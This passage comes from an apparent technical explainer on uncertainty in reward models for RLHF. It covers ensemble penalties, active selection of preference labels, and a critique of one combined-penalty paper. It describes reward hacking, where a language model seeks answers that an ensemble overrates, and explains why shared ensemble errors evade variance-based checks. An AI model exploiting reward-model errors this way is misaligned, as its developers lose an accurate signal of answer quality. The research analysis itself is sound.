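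Under that rule, the first group loses 0.7 points so that the second can gain 0.1. More labels won't change this, because neither group is mistaken. The rule may still be defensible, and a similar one made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, but it has to be justified by fairness or harm rather than uncertainty. If the assistant can ask which group a user belongs to, it can give each group the response it prefers, for an average of 1.35, higher than if it gave everyone X or everyone Y.

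Even when the spread reflects ignorance, uncertainty alone is not enough reason for caution. Under the usual training objective, the ideal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β weights the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging this exponential over the possible scores raises an uncertain answer's effective score, because high scores get the most weight. For normally distributed scores, the increase is variance/(2β). With β = 0.5, X gets 1.04 and Y gets 1.66.

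The sign changes only if we also assume an adversary that can lower the scores but incurs a penalty for doing so, which gives 0.96 for X and 0.94 for Y. This additional assumption seems reasonable for a language model searching for answers the reward model overrates.

The adversary's version also covers the other common rules. It approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero. The variance formula is safe only when the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Suppose eight members score an answer 2 and two score it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact cautious score is −0.84, but the variance formula gives −5.8, far below any member's score. With only five members, the variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71%.

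### Cautious optimisation in practice

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports an early test of these rules on language models. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers, so that they could measure the "true" quality of any answer. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, varying only the random seed, and used them either to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers or to train a language model.

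In one set of runs, a random 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. The experiments compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Using ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models to pick the best of many answers improved true quality more than using a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the plain average eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules did not. In language model training, the cautious rules reduced this problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour removed it. Without an ensemble, removing it took a penalty twenty times as large, which made the language model noticeably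 worse.

Variance within the ensemble also started much higher with flipped labels, even though all five members trained on the same labels. Presumably they fitted the wrong labels in different ways. As the language model trained in these noisy runs, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the plain average but only about 20% under the variance penalty, so the penalty steered the model away from answers on which the ensemble disagreed.

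But random flips imitate disagreement poorly. Two annotators who each err 25% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is realistic, but these simulated annotators all share one ranking and err equally often on every pair. This noise should add a similar amount to the spread of every answer, so subtracting the spread hardly affects which answer wins. In case B, the disagreement is concentrated on answers of a particular length, so the penalty would push the language model away from those answers, an effect the experiment didn't test.

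The experiments also don't support a particular multiplier. The variance run just described used 0.1, but many other values worked too. Hahami and colleagues would set the multiplier to 1/(2β), which is 50 for the penalty weight β = 0.01 used in these experiments. They suggest that developers who tune the multiplier may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

Later results were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found that taking the lowest score in an ensemble was generally worse than the alternatives, and that faults common to all members survived every way of combining their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives formulas that show why a penalty can't fix these shared faults.

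| Correlation between members' errors | Error variance of the average score | Expected variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When the errors become correlated, the average score becomes three times as unreliable by this measure, but the variance used to calculate the penalty halves.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the ensemble's members share. The paper proves that the scores would stay the same if every answer's true quality changed by some amount and every member's error changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality. Random error in that measure looks just like a shared error, so the paper recommends two measures that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a program that verifies answers and a judge model outside the ensemble.

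*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) aims to use less compute than an ensemble by having the reward model predict a calibrated range for each answer's score. It uses these ranges in a training method that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and standardises the scores. Suppose three decent answers score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a confusing one mistakenly gets 5. After standardisation, the confusing answer has 1.73 and the others have between −0.63 and −0.52, so training pushes the language model towards the confusing answer and away from the three decent ones. Giving less weight to uncertain scores should reduce this effect, provided the predicted range is wide for the confusing answer.

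### Choosing which labels to buy

Case C needs new labels, because caution only postpones the problem. Gleave and Irving's ensemble did no better than random choice at selecting which comparisons to label. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same Reddit comparisons in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* and traced part of the failure to redundancy. Developers buy labels in batches, and the most uncertain comparisons are often uncertain for the same reason. The pool had more than 90,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and when Melo and colleagues selected by uncertainty alone, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

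Their method adds two numbers for each comparison. The first is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, and the second increases with the prompt's distance from those already chosen, measured in the language model's internal representations. They collected labels in batches of 320 and retrained the ensemble, a set of small networks on a frozen language model, after each batch.

The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well on the Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were outside the training pool. Mutual information alone gave no benefit on Reddit and some benefit on the news articles. The reduction on Reddit was about the same when the frozen language model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

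When Melo and colleagues replaced mutual information with the total uncertainty of the prediction, the method did much worse. Total uncertainty is highest when the predicted probability is near 0.5, so it also selects pairs like those in cases A and B. But they tested only how well the ensemble predicted labels, not whether a language model trained on it gave better answers.

Newer results suggest that this gap matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models, used an ensemble to choose which two answers a judge should compare, and trained a reward model and a language model on the resulting labels. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

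| How the pair was chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality, with random draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that the uncertainty allows | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair made the language model worse than choosing at random. For the reward model, the difference was below 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues regard as insignificant. Pairs with a large gap in quality between the answers were better for both models, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them trained a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. The rule that selects these pairs still uses the spread, but to find pairs in which one answer might be far better than the other.

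This result doesn't rule out buying labels for case C. The method chooses two answers to every prompt but doesn't choose which prompts to label, so it can't target knitting questions. The labels also came from a language model, so they leave out people's inconsistency and their differences in taste. The negative result from Oh and colleagues has the same weakness.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends the opposite kind of pair, near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous. The earlier formula for the standard error of a margin partly supports this, since a label gives the most information about the margin when people split evenly. But a precise estimate of a tiny margin is of little use for teaching a language model what a good answer looks like. People also waver most on near-ties, and hidden ties are likely among them. The best pair to label therefore depends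 on whether the aim is an accurate reward model or a better language model.

### Penalising both kinds of uncertainty at once

Singha proposes combining ensemble spread and variability among annotators in a single penalty. Each action's estimated value is divided by a number that grows with both. With the settings in the experiments, the formula is

adjusted value = mean / (1 + ensemble spread + annotator spread)

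X scores 1.0/1.2 = 0.83 and Y scores 1.3/1.6 = 0.81, so X ranks higher, whether the spreads come entirely from disagreement within the ensemble or entirely from disagreement among annotators. The method measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately but then adds them, which discards the information a developer would need to choose between buying labels and asking the user.

Division also causes a problem when the mean is negative, because it gives more uncertain actions higher values. For example, two actions with a mean of −1 and total spreads of 0.2 and 0.6 get values of −0.83 and −0.63. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the value only for positive means.

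The main tests use small grids in which an agent moves towards a goal worth 10 points. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and "trap" squares give a deceptive 4 points. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. This fell to 9 with the penalty for annotator spread alone, to 4 with the penalty for ensemble spread alone, and to about zero with both.

But the three annotators are simulated. According to the paper's appendix, each reports the true reward plus random noise, and the third one's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else. The typical spread among the three is therefore about 0.6 on a trap and 0.2 elsewhere. Because the simulation makes the spread larger on traps, penalising it predictably helps the agent avoid them.

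Real annotators may do the reverse. In the medicine example, most of them agree on the dangerous answer, so the spread in their labels is a poor indicator of the danger. In case B, they split evenly between two harmless answers, and the penalty would apply to both.

The reported returns are also puzzling. The agent's average true return on the smallest grid was −4.0, the return for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its average observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by going straight to the goal. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the absolute difference between the two, which would be 13.1, but reports 3.2. An agent can easily avoid traps if it never reaches the goal, so the low number of trap visits is hard to interpret until these figures are reconciled.

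A fairer test would use real annotators, have some of them judge the same items twice, and include items designed to fool most of them. It should also compare the combined penalty with a simpler policy that uses the two measurements separately, buying more labels when the ensemble's spread is wide and asking the user when annotators persistently disagree.
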